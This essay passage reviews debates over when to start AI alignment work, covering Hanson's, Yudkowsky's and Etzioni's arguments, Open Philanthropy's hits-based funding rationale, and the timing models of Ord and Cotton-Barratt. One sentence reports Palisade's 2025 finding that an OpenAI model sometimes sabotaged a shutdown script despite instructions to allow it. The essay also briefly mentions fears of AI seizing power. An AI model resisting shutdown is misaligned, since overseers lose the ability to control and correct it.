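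Hanson said he was puzzled that so many experts rejected the sudden scenario but still thought AI risk was urgent. This was much or all of their reason. A commenter on *[Linkpost] Robin Hanson*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2022 essay, pointed out that Paul Christiano did not expect lumpy progress but still worried that AIs might seize power. The commenter thought Hanson should find the faulty premise in Christiano's argument rather than offer a separate argument for safety.

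Byrnes also thought that waiting would waste the best chances to influence the design, because the world could more easily give up a dangerous line of research decades before it succeeded than after someone had posted working code online. That may be true, but it assumes that safety researchers could make a convincing case against a design while it was still weak, and no such case stopped companies from scaling up neural networks.

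### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Hanson suggested that people who worried about starting too late could set up a system to track AI progress, so that they would know when to start. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that nobody would agree on what such a system showed.

Yudkowsky began with an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. When three real students sat together, nobody reported it in five of the eight groups. Each person looked at the others, saw calm faces and stayed calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but Yudkowsky thought it works mainly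 because everyone hears it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving.

Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that there would be signs of AGI's approach but no clear signal that it was time to act. He argued that outsiders don't know what the leading project knows, and that researchers judge how far off AGI is by how hard their own work feels. That work always feels hard, he thought, even though one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years before. He had once asked a panel of eminent researchers, most of whom were sure AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely would not do within two years. After a silence, two of them made tentative suggestions.

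One panellist was confident that within two years no program would get 80 or 90 percent of Winograd schemas right. These are sentences containing a pronoun that a reader can interpret only with some common sense. The forecast seems to have held. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored about 71 percent in February 2019, but another model had reached 90 percent by that November, soon after the two years ended.

Yudkowsky's historical examples need some correction:

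- **Wilbur Wright.** Yudkowsky wrote that in 1901, two years before the first powered flight, Wright told his brother that it was fifty years away. Wright told this story himself, in a speech in Paris in 1908, and said it had made him distrust predictions. He was remembering a discouraged remark from a bad season of gliding.
- **Enrico Fermi.** Yudkowsky wrote that in 1939 Fermi was 90 percent sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. According to the physicist Leo Szilard, Fermi called it a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague asked what that meant, said ten percent. Within weeks he was doing experiments to find out. Yudkowsky also recalled Fermi saying a year later that nuclear power was fifty years away, but admitted that he had lost the source.
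- **Ernest Rutherford.** Yudkowsky wrote that in 1933 Rutherford dismissed energy from atomic fission as "moonshine". Rutherford did use the word, but about transforming atoms in general. Nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938.

Experts can be wrong about an invention that is only a few years away. But Yudkowsky picked cases in which they underestimated how soon an invention would arrive, and AI researchers in the 1960s made the opposite mistake. The nuclear case also partly contradicts his thesis. The discovery of fission did alarm the people who understood it, and by the end of 1939 physicists in Germany, Britain and the United States had warned their governments about a possible bomb without waiting for everyone to agree. A charity can fund alignment research in the same way, so the lack of a public alarm matters less to a donor who is willing to act alone.

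Yudkowsky's other evidence was a survey of machine-learning researchers. Some were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance that this would happen within 44 years. Others were asked when machines could take over every occupation, and they said 121 years. Yudkowsky concluded that the researchers had no real model of the future. Hanson used the same inconsistency to argue that nobody should trust the shorter figure. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay attributed the gap to the order of the survey's questions. The people asked about occupations had first given dates for several particular jobs, so they probably felt obliged to give a much later date for the last job to be automated.

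His best argument was about habit. When MIRI had less money, he had learned that people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning that a year later. He expected the same of researchers who meant to work on alignment later, so he asked them for a schedule of what they would do and when. One reader suggested that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, so a community could choose a threshold, even a slightly arbitrary one, and rehearse its response.

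### Etzioni's canaries

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, came closest to proposing such thresholds. In February 2020 he published an article in MIT Technology Review on how to tell whether AI was about to destroy civilisation. The LessWrong post *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* reproduces it with objections. Miners used to take canaries underground because bad air killed the birds first. Etzioni named four achievements that would serve as canaries for AI:

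1. programs that formulate their own learning problems, as a teenager who wants to drive decides to take lessons and practise parking;
2. cars that drive themselves as well as people do;
3. AI doctors that can interview patients, consult colleagues and handle complications;
4. programs that can pass a limited Turing test by having a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

Oren Etzioni argued that certain advances in AI would serve as early warnings, like canaries collapsing in a coal mine. After such a warning, he wrote, people would have "ample time" to design off-switches and decide on red lines that AI must not cross. Until then, he agreed with Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

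The critic on LessWrong mostly agreed that these achievements would be significant but drew the opposite conclusion. The critic argued that a machine that can do a doctor's whole job is nearly an AGI, so the warning would come when little time remained. In February 2020, the critic compared Etzioni's plan to funding disease control only after a local epidemic had started. Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, listed the assumptions behind Etzioni's article and noted that people should start worrying much sooner if there would not be ample time after the canaries collapsed.

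Conversation was the first of Etzioni's canaries, or warning signs, to appear. He had told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit in his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do, but Alexa couldn't answer. From its release in November 2022, ChatGPT could answer such questions and discuss most subjects at length. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. They judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. Etzioni had left the full Turing test off his list because he thought a machine that passed it would already have reached human level.

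Self-driving cars have reached the second milestone in some places. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. In 2025 its researchers reported that in 56.7 million miles of driving, its cars had about 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same roads. But Waymo operates only in areas it has prepared for, while a person can drive almost anywhere.

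The warning sign about AI doctors has partly appeared. In a study published in 2025, specialists rated a Google system above family doctors on 30 of 32 measures, but the consultations were typed conversations with actors playing patients. Regulators still let AI treat people without a doctor only for narrow tasks. The warning sign about AI formulating its own learning problems is the hardest to judge. AI agents now plan and run experiments on other models, but a person usually chooses the aim, whereas the teenager in Etzioni's example wanted to drive without anyone telling her to.

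Etzioni expected people to start preparing when they saw certain warning signs, which he called canaries, and to some extent they did. In 2023 thousands of people signed a letter asking AI laboratories to pause, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement comparing the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety. Hanson's fear that early warnings would make the public ignore later ones now looks exaggerated. Yudkowsky was also too pessimistic about what people would notice. He had imagined that in the last years before AGI, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation.

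But the preparations Etzioni had in mind were still incomplete years later. In 2025 the research group Palisade found that an OpenAI model sometimes sabotaged the script meant to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. That September, more than 200 prominent people were still asking governments to agree on red lines.

According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, people had also proposed playing chess, playing Go and making art as signs that AGI was near, but most observers did not conclude that it was when computers did these things. Yudkowsky had predicted that each person who proposed an alarm would choose something completely different from the last. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) came close to proving him right with tests that included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of faultless code and translating mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check.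 Choosing signs more methodically might help, and in *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed asking experts to map which advances depend on which others, then watching the ones that many others need.

Expert opinion is also an unsteady guide. The careers charity 80,000 Hours described its swings in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. After new reasoning models came out in late 2024, many experts expected AGI soon. They grew sceptical during 2025, then in early 2026 suddenly began predicting an explosion of progress. Meanwhile, AI had been "gradually but relentlessly" becoming more useful every month. Hanson could fairly claim that progress was as smooth as he had said, but this didn't help people agree on how close AGI was.

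### Slow technologies

In 2025 Hanson still advised patience, with more emphasis on the economy. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, "GPT" stands for "general purpose technology", such as steam or electricity. Economists had found that these took decades to have a large effect, because firms had to reorganise their work and acquire other equipment to use with them. He compared the excitement about AI to the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. He thought transformative AI would probably come eventually, though perhaps only after a falling population had interrupted innovation. When a reader proposed a bet on unemployment and the economic impact of AI at the end of the decade, he said he'd bet that they would not go far outside their usual ranges.

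Hanson had already underestimated how quickly customers would pay for AI. He bet that the GPT line of language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. Forecasters on Metaculus put his chance of winning at about 0.1 percent (*Will Robin Hanson win a bet that the GPT line of language*), and OpenAI's revenue in 2024 alone was about $3.7 billion. That revenue is a small part of the world economy, so he can lose this bet and still be right about AI's larger effects.

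But his view that adoption is slow creates a problem for his tracking system. In 2019 he recommended watching how automated American jobs were becoming. He had studied ratings of about 800 occupations over twenty years and found that little had changed. But if firms take decades to reorganise around a new technology, those ratings will lag far behind what the technology can do. An AI could be capable of causing harm long before most firms had worked out how to use it.

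## Why did Open Philanthropy fund the work despite the objection?

Robin Hanson advised donors to invest their money and wait. Holden Karnofsky had made a similar case to Jaan Tallinn in 2011, but by 2016 he had changed his mind. He was then running Open Philanthropy, which was giving away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Karnofsky explained his change of mind in several texts that year, the earliest of which was mainly about the more general question of whether a funder should support work that will probably achieve nothing.

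### Grants that will probably fail

In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that Open Philanthropy was willing to back projects with a more than 90 percent chance of failure. He imagined two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 early deaths, while the other has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 percent chance of doing nothing. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, since 10 percent of 5,000 is 500, so he considered them equally good. Hits-based giving means funding many projects of the second kind, in the expectation that a few large successes, the "hits", will make up for the failures.

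He had three reasons for thinking that the best grants would often be risky. Philanthropists don't have to make a profit or satisfy a wide public, so they can support ideas that companies and governments can't. Venture capitalists already take such risks, and they make most of their money from a few investments. And some donors had had great success with projects that nobody had a clear reason to think would work. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on farming in poor countries that led to the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick was, by one account, the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States spent heavily on a legal movement that changed the profession, though they could not have predicted its success.

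These examples may mislead because people remember successes and forget failures. Karnofsky replied that these donors were already among the most prominent in their fields, so he had not picked them from an enormous crowd. That partly answers the concern, but it leaves open how many failed projects each donor paid for. The first two examples also offered quicker feedback than alignment research. Plant breeders could compare harvests every season, and doctors could soon see whether a hormone prevented ovulation, but nobody in 2016 could try out a safety method on an AGI. The legal movement is a closer match, because its donors also had to wait many years to find out whether they had achieved anything.

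Open Philanthropy would therefore stop insisting on several things that careful funders usually want. It would not require strong evidence, because evidence is expensive to gather and ideas that already have it have usually found other donors. It would not require experts to agree. Karnofsky thought it a bad sign if no expert shared his view, but he was prepared to take a side where experts disagreed. Staff would not have to avoid controversy. Nor would they have to be able to justify every grant fully in writing, since that requirement might lead them to avoid good grants that were hard to explain. They could even take advice from friends who stood to benefit, as long as they disclosed the connection. Karnofsky judged each requirement by whether it would have discouraged the biggest successes imaginable.

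By this standard, a funder could go ahead even if most AI researchers thought alignment research premature. But Karnofsky knew that a funder could excuse almost any grant this way, so he wanted staff to understand a field deeply, or to trust someone who did, and to consider the worst plausible result of a grant as well as the best. They also had to admit their doubts and never deceive anyone. Two careful people could follow all of these good habits and still disagree about whether to fund MIRI.

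### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy in September 2016, Karnofsky wrote that he first heard about the risk from AI in 2007 and found it fascinating and plausible. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's arguments, so he originally assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them. He later guessed that these counterarguments concerned the difference between tools and agents.

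After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in the risks of advanced AI, or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular reason to dismiss them. In 2014 he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Instead, it drew a lot of praise, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and Karnofsky found the criticisms unconvincing. None of the AI researchers whose criticisms he saw made his own argument about tools. The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 convinced him that there were no hidden counterarguments. He decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

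He had also learned more about machine learning. Reinforcement learning made agents look easier to build than tools, and the inner workings of deep neural networks were very hard to inspect. He had earlier thought both unlikely.

He also changed his mind on a broader question, the importance of what he called "feedback loops", in which people try something, see how it goes and adjust. He used to think that hardly anyone achieved much without them. Reading about the history of philanthropy and science weakened this belief, because long-term planning or plain reasoning had produced more successes than he expected. His examples included Bell Labs and the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, whose views on slavery and women's rights were far ahead of his time. He still thought feedback loops were powerful and that many of his new allies undervalued them.

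Karnofsky was right to stop treating the experts' silence as a sign that they had good counterarguments. But most of this history concerns whether the danger was real. Someone could have discovered everything he did and still thought 2015 was too early to start the research.

### The case he made in May 2016

He addressed the timing in a May post for Open Philanthropy, which was then still a partnership between GiveWell and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. He announced that AI risk would be a major priority for the year. Open Philanthropy was largely betting its senior staff's time, because he knew of few grants that were ready to make.

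He had long considered the problem important and neglected, and his main doubt had been whether anyone could do anything about it. He wrote that he had put "significant weight" on the prematurity argument, which holds that the methods behind transformative AI would be so different from current ones that technical work would very probably be irrelevant. He gave two reasons for no longer accepting it.

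The first was that Karnofsky now saw at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. If it came that soon, there would be less time for the methods to change, so research on current methods would be more likely to matter. In the symbols used earlier, if *T* is less than 20 years away, then *A*, the date when the architecture becomes known, is probably close or already past. Karnofsky only had to think AI was likely enough to arrive early that it was worth preparing for.

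His other reason came from conversations about open technical problems, which had persuaded him that a substantial amount of work was worth doing regardless of when transformative AI arrived. His examples included programs that learn what people value, along with several problems that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would soon cover, and he added a link to the paper in June. He also thought that supporting researchers could be worthwhile even if their early work proved useless, because the field would grow.

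Karnofsky said that if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years were negligible, he would still make AI risk one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but would not give it such high priority. He considered a 20-year timeline urgent for a philanthropist because organisations and fields grow slowly.

Before publishing, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked 35 AI researchers they didn't know well for conversations, making a particular effort to find sceptics. They held 25, about three-quarters of them with senior researchers or tenure-track academics, and met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. Most of the researchers had not thought much about the risks, but those with views seemed generally supportive, and Karnofsky counted this slightly in favour of his plans. This is weak evidence, because a few prominent people whom he suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, and researchers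 who haven't considered a question have little reason to disagree with a large funder about it.

The May post ends with Karnofsky's reservations. He called his forecast highly debatable and worried that he and his advisers were in an "echo chamber". Alarming press coverage might bring premature regulation. AI companies might do all the necessary work anyway, and planning for something so distant and poorly understood might be futile. Catastrophic accidents might also be fairly easy to prevent, in which case early work "will look in hindsight like a poor use of resources". He planned to reconsider in about a year how senior staff spent their time.

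### Where the 10 percent came from

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 10 percent or more, and highly confident that the figure would be at least 1 percent. He gave examples of what would probably count as "transformative", including AI that could do most of the full-time jobs that existed in 2016, unaided and for about the same cost as a human worker.

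He started with surveys. In the one he thought most useful, leading AI researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10 percent chance of AI that could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. But he suspected they had answered without much thought, so he gave the result little weight. He also quoted Andrew Ng's remark about Mars. He thought Ng might be right about some kinds of AI, but he could find no systematic argument for the view.

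Karnofsky relied much more on three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were working with three others on a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do but machines could not. It wasn't clear that the list was very long, or that anything on it required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky thought that deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar importance, might be enough for transformative AI. Together, the group's estimates implied at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

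This was a better method than asking for a date, because it forced people to name the obstacles. They thought the difficulty of learning from unlabelled data might slow progress, and Ng had also named this obstacle. But outsiders couldn't check the reasoning, because the list was unpublished. Karnofsky told readers not to expect to be convinced, since he had formed his view in many undocumented conversations.

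It was also unclear how accurate such forecasts usually are. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of predictions made ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much, because many were too vague to judge and others were hard to check against the facts. Luke Muehlhauser was working for Open Philanthropy by then, so the funder had investigated a weakness in its own case and published the result.

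### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation combines the two reasons. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. The other inputs are invented: present safety research has a 50 percent chance of being relevant if transformative AI arrives in that time, and a 5 percent chance if it arrives later or never. The early case contributes 10% × 50%, or 5 percentage points, and the other case contributes 90% × 5%, or 4.5 points. The research therefore has a 9.5 percent chance of being relevant, and just over half of that comes from the early case, even though that case will probably not happen.

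In general, if *p* is the chance of early arrival, *a* the chance of relevance in the early case and *b* the chance of relevance otherwise, the total is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* = *b* + *p* × (*a* − *b*).

Changing one or more of the inputs gives these results:

| Chance of arrival within 20 years | Relevance if early | Relevance otherwise | Total | Share from the early case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
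| 10% | 50% | 5% | 9.5% | 53% |
| 20% | 50% | 5% | 14% | 71% |
| 1% | 50% | 5% | 5.5% | 9% |
| 0% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 5.5% | 18% |
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 5.9% | 85% |
| 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 10% |

If there is no chance of early arrival, the total falls by nearly half, which fits Karnofsky's remark that he would keep the cause but rank it lower. A 1 percent chance, the only figure he was highly confident in, lowers the total almost as much. His decision to give AI such high priority therefore depended on the figure he was less confident in.

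The last row describes a sceptic like Pei Wang, who thought researchers couldn't make an AGI safe before they knew its design. If early work is almost certain to be irrelevant whenever AI arrives, then *a* and *b* are equal, and no forecast of the arrival date would persuade this sceptic. Karnofsky therefore needed his second reason, that useful work existed, as much as his 10 percent estimate.

The calculation probably overstates the value of the later case. If AI is fifty years away, other people have decades to do the same research, perhaps better. If they would have done half of the relevant work anyway, the 4.5 points fall to 2.25, and the early case accounts for 69 percent of the total.

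### Small chances and enormous stakes

Whether the research was worth funding also depended on how much it would reduce the risk if it proved relevant. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a $10 million programme has a 9.5 percent chance of being relevant, and that if it is relevant it lowers the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, it would save 7,600 lives on average, at about $1,300 each. Alexander Berger, who now runs Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that well-studied health programmes can save a life for around $5,000. The research would therefore save nearly four times as many lives per dollar. But if it lowered the risk by only one in a million, each life would cost about $13,000, and the health programmes would save more than twice as many lives per dollar.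 Nobody could have known in 2016 which figure was closer to the truth.

If the funder also counts future generations, the stakes become so large that almost any probability seems enough to justify funding the work. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", a name that came from MIRI. In the thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises in return to do good on an unimaginable scale. You think he is lying, but if the promise is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify handing it over.

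Karnofsky had once made this objection to funding work on AI risk, but in his background post he explained why he no longer thought it applied. He did not consider 10 percent a tiny probability, and he had not chosen it merely because he couldn't rule it out. He would have given a lower figure if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied, or if his advisers had been more doubtful. He gave 5 percent or less to developments that might sound about as likely, such as meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years. In September he added that the staff of MIRI and FHI also seldom argued from tiny probabilities, and usually claimed that the important scenarios had at least a 1 or 10 percent chance.

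This is a good answer about the arrival date, but the calculation also includes a small probability and an unmeasured one. Karnofsky thought a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, because people would take precautions, and he gave no estimate of how much early research would reduce the risk.

The funder protects itself better by dividing its money among causes. Berger explained that it doesn't try to compare human lives, animal suffering and the survival of humanity in a single unit. Instead, it gives each outlook a share of the budget based on how much weight it puts on that outlook's values. If its estimate about AI is wrong, it can then waste the money for AI without also losing the money for malaria.

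The comparison with venture capital is misleading because a grant can also do harm. In *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, one contributor pointed out that shares in a limited company generally can't be worth less than zero to their owners, however much damage the company does. A charity could make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by intensifying competition among AI laboratories. If the grant in the invented example also had a 5 percent chance of doing as much harm as relevant work would do good, the net figure would fall from 9.5 to 4.5.

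Karnofsky told funders to consider the worst plausible case, but the harms he described in May were misleading publicity, bad regulation, and researchers becoming hostile or taking the subject less seriously. He didn't mention speeding up AI, and less than a year later Open Philanthropy announced its $30 million grant to OpenAI. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board to help oversee its work on safety and governance. It is harder to judge whether that influence justified helping a company that was building advanced AI than whether the research was premature.

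### How would a funder know it was wrong?

A funder that expects most of its grants to fail can explain away a long run of failures. Suppose each grant from a good fund has a 10 percent chance of becoming a hit, and each grant from a poor fund has a 2 percent chance. The chance of making twenty grants without a hit is then about 12 percent for the good fund and 67 percent for the poor one. Twenty failures are therefore evidence of a poor fund, but its manager could plausibly blame bad luck. In alignment research, even counting the hits is difficult, because nobody can be sure a safety method works until someone builds the AI that needs it.

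Peter Wildeford noticed the problem within months. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016), he proposed a study to answer that question and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

Open Philanthropy's staff also began recording numerical predictions about their grants in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) gives the example of an employee who is 70 percent confident that a grantee will reach a certain milestone within a year. The employee is well calibrated if about 70 percent of the predictions made with that confidence come true. But Prieto warned that the people who made the predictions usually scored them too, and that the scored predictions were not a random sample. The method is also better at showing whether a grantee did what it planned than whether the plan would make advanced AI safer.

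The funder has since rewritten its 2016 essay. In Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, staff are more cautious about their own estimates, which they suspect are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. They say this can be a reason to choose a safer grant even when a riskier one looks better on paper. They also try to fund only groups with clear goals and turn down projects if they can't tell what success would look like. In 2016 Karnofsky had emphasized backing strong leaders with few or no conditions more than staff do now. Some early alignment research would have had difficulty meeting the newer standard.

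The successes in the rewritten essay include protein design, housing reform and the treatment of farm animals. The disappointments include genetic methods of fighting malaria that have not yet saved lives. AI safety is in neither group, although the funder elsewhere counts it among its biggest achievements.

### Advice from friends

Karnofsky disclosed in the post that the three researchers behind the 10 percent figure were close friends of his. All three also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he recommended to readers who wanted to know what technical work was possible, so the same small group supplied much of the support for both of his reasons. Amodei and Paul Christiano, both advisers to Open Philanthropy, were working at OpenAI when it received its grant.

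People who share an outlook are likely to make the same mistakes, so six forecasts from people who have spent months discussing the question together are much weaker evidence than six independent ones. They can still be right, though, and in 2013 Steinhardt had a better idea than Eliezer Yudkowsky of where neural networks were going.

Karnofsky answered that avoiding friends would be worse. He argued that if a few grants produce most of the good, a funder who refuses to hear from the people whose judgement it most values may miss those grants. He promised to tell whoever made the decision about connections, look for the best counterarguments, and consult staff who had no personal stake. In September he thought his social circle had played a relatively minor part in changing his mind about the effective altruism movement. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI before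 joining Open Philanthropy.

The promised disclosure was to decision-makers, and in August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about its staff's personal relationships with the organisations it funded. It may have had good privacy reasons, but outsiders lost one of their few ways to judge how independent the advice was.

### The funder's later verdict

Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, quoted Karnofsky's 10 percent forecast and called both it and the early spending on building the field "very prescient in hindsight". In a September 2026 interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said the early bets on AI had "aged really well". He still gave the original reason for them, that an unlikely event with a very large effect can deserve attention.

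Berger has an interest in saying this, but he was not one of the original believers. He had worked on global health and policy, and in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) he recalled doubting that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. Each year he half expected progress to slow, but it didn't. His organisation has increased its funding in response. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026.

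He praised the forecast and the growth of the field but was less pleased with the technical research. In the 2025 report he admitted that the funder had expanded its support for such research too slowly, partly because it couldn't hire enough qualified senior people and partly because its past technical grants had been disappointing. He thought it had been slow to notice that progress in AI was making the research more productive. A year later he explained that more capable models had made safety experiments more tractable, and the funder had increased its technical grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

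This is partly what the sceptics had predicted. Karnofsky had argued in 2013 that the work would become much easier once people had an AI to experiment on. He later gave two reasons for starting anyway. Rapid progress has made the first, his forecast, look good, although the forecast runs to 2036 and a single outcome can't show whether 10 percent was the right figure. The second, his belief that useful technical work was already possible, has less support from Open Philanthropy's own experience. But the disappointing results are hard to interpret, because a hits-based funder expects most of its grants to disappoint.

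## How could the funding pay off if the early research proved useless?

Open Philanthropy found its early technical grants disappointing, but it had also paid people to spend years thinking about alignment. If those people were ready when the real work began, the money could pay off even if nobody used their papers.

In the earlier example, the architecture of dangerous AI becomes known in 2035 and the systems arrive in 2045. If a handful of researchers would need fifteen years from then to make the systems safe, but a large field would need only five, donors who enlarge the field before 2035 move the finishing date from 2050 to 2040, even if nothing learned before 2035 is useful afterwards.

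A sceptic can reply that the field could grow after 2035, when recruits would be easier to find. Recruits who start in 2040 would finish in 2045, just in time, if training takes five years, but in 2048, too late, if it takes eight. The case for field-building therefore depends on how long a field takes to grow, and a person can accept it without any idea what AGI will look like.

### Research later, recruits now

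The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asked when different kinds of work are worth most. He began with a reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. He imagined someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer. She may then find that AI wasn't the greatest danger, that another part of the problem mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. She couldn't be blamed for not foreseeing this, but she could have relied less on luck by waiting.

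Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Ord used the term "course setting" for working out which direction a movement should take. This work does more good before the movement has gone far in the wrong direction. Self-improvement is similar. A person who plans to take a degree should take it early, to have more years to use it, and an organisation should fix its management early for the same reason.

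Ord expected the most benefit from growing the movement. Invested money might double in two or three decades, but a movement can grow by more than 10 percent a year until it has reached the people who are easiest to interest. Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. That would take growth of about 20 percent a year for 25 years. Money growing at 5 percent a year would slightly more than triple in that time. He warned that a movement that grew too fast might lose its values or fall apart.

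Ord was least sure about serial depth, the need to do some steps in sequence. If a solution needs ten discoveries that each take two years and depend on the one before, it will take twenty years however many people work on it. This is the only one of his reasons that favours starting the research itself, and it applies only if researchers can make the first discoveries before they know the architecture. Ord couldn't tell how far ahead they would need to begin, and the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

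Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much if done early. If both figures have the same baseline, an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth more than a hundred hours of research that year. Ord didn't derive either number, and he thought better models might lead to different conclusions.

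Ord thus conceded most of what the sceptics had claimed about research. One of his reasons for the low figure was that later researchers would have better tools, a point Karnofsky had made to Jaan Tallinn in 2011. Ord made exceptions for early research that might show whether a risk was credible, or make the subject respectable enough for universities to take it up. A movement that never got beyond abstractions would also struggle to keep its donors and recruits. But in each case he valued the research for its effect on the field's size or direction. A sceptic could accept all this and dispute only how much research a field must do before anyone will join it.

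Ord would have put off much of the research but started building the field immediately, whereas Robin Hanson wanted to put off both doing the research and building a field.

### Preparing for an early arrival

Ord's advice assumes that the field has time to grow. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI, considers what to do if it doesn't. The paper compares AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years, with AI that arrives "later", in 20 to 70 years. Almost everyone thought the later period much more likely, but only people already aware of the problem in 2015 could prepare for an early arrival. A richer world would have decades to prepare for a late one.

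Nobody knew even roughly how hard the safety problem was, so Cotton-Barratt assumed that each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra researcher-year helps a hundred times as much when the total is 10 as when it is 1,000.

His formula compares the value of a little extra work on the soon case (S) with the value of a little extra work on the later case (L):

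*v*(S) / *v*(L) = (*p*(S) / *p*(L)) × (*n*(S) / *n*(L)) × (*r*(L) / *r*(S)).

- *p* is the chance that people will face that case.
- *n* is how relevant work done now would be to it, which allows for nearsightedness.
- *r* is the total effort that people will have put into it by the time they need a solution. This ratio is upside down because extra work matters less where there is already more of it.

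He asked colleagues at FHI for estimates. The median answers were 0.22 for relative likelihood, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for effort, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable, even though that case was less than a quarter as likely.

This version assumes that work done now doesn't bring in more work later, which leaves out Ord's main point. Cotton-Barratt therefore tried assuming that it does, so that a 1 percent increase in the total work done on a problem remains a 1 percent increase until the deadline, whenever that is. The value of extra work on each case then depends on how likely the case is and how little work it has received so far. His colleagues' median guess was that the later case had received three times as much work as the soon case. The value of work on the soon case relative to the later case is then 0.22 × 3,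 or 0.66, so work on the later case comes out about one and a half times as valuable.

The truth probably lies between the two versions, as Cotton-Barratt thought, but estimates of the inputs varied widely, with those for the effort ratio alone running from 1.4 to 30. The first formula makes work on the later case about eight times as valuable as work on the soon case if every input takes its lowest estimate, and work on the soon case about 150 times as valuable if every input takes its highest. He acknowledged that the assumption about doubling also matters a good deal. He concluded only that neither case should be ignored and that people might be neglecting the soon case.

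He also explained why they would neglect it. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1 percent chance of happening will almost certainly seem to have wasted the time, because when an event doesn't happen, people tend to think it never could have. The same hindsight affects anyone who judges whether alignment research began too early.

Like the sceptics, Cotton-Barratt did not expect superintelligent systems to have the architectures of the day, but he saw this as a possible reason to build up the ability to do safety research over the long term. Both views are in the summary of Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, which records a $119,670 grant to him for more work on these questions. The abstract of the proposal, from the Global Priorities Project, recommends direct work on safety if human-level AI is near, but theory and "capability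 building" if it is distant.

### Problems that researchers would take up

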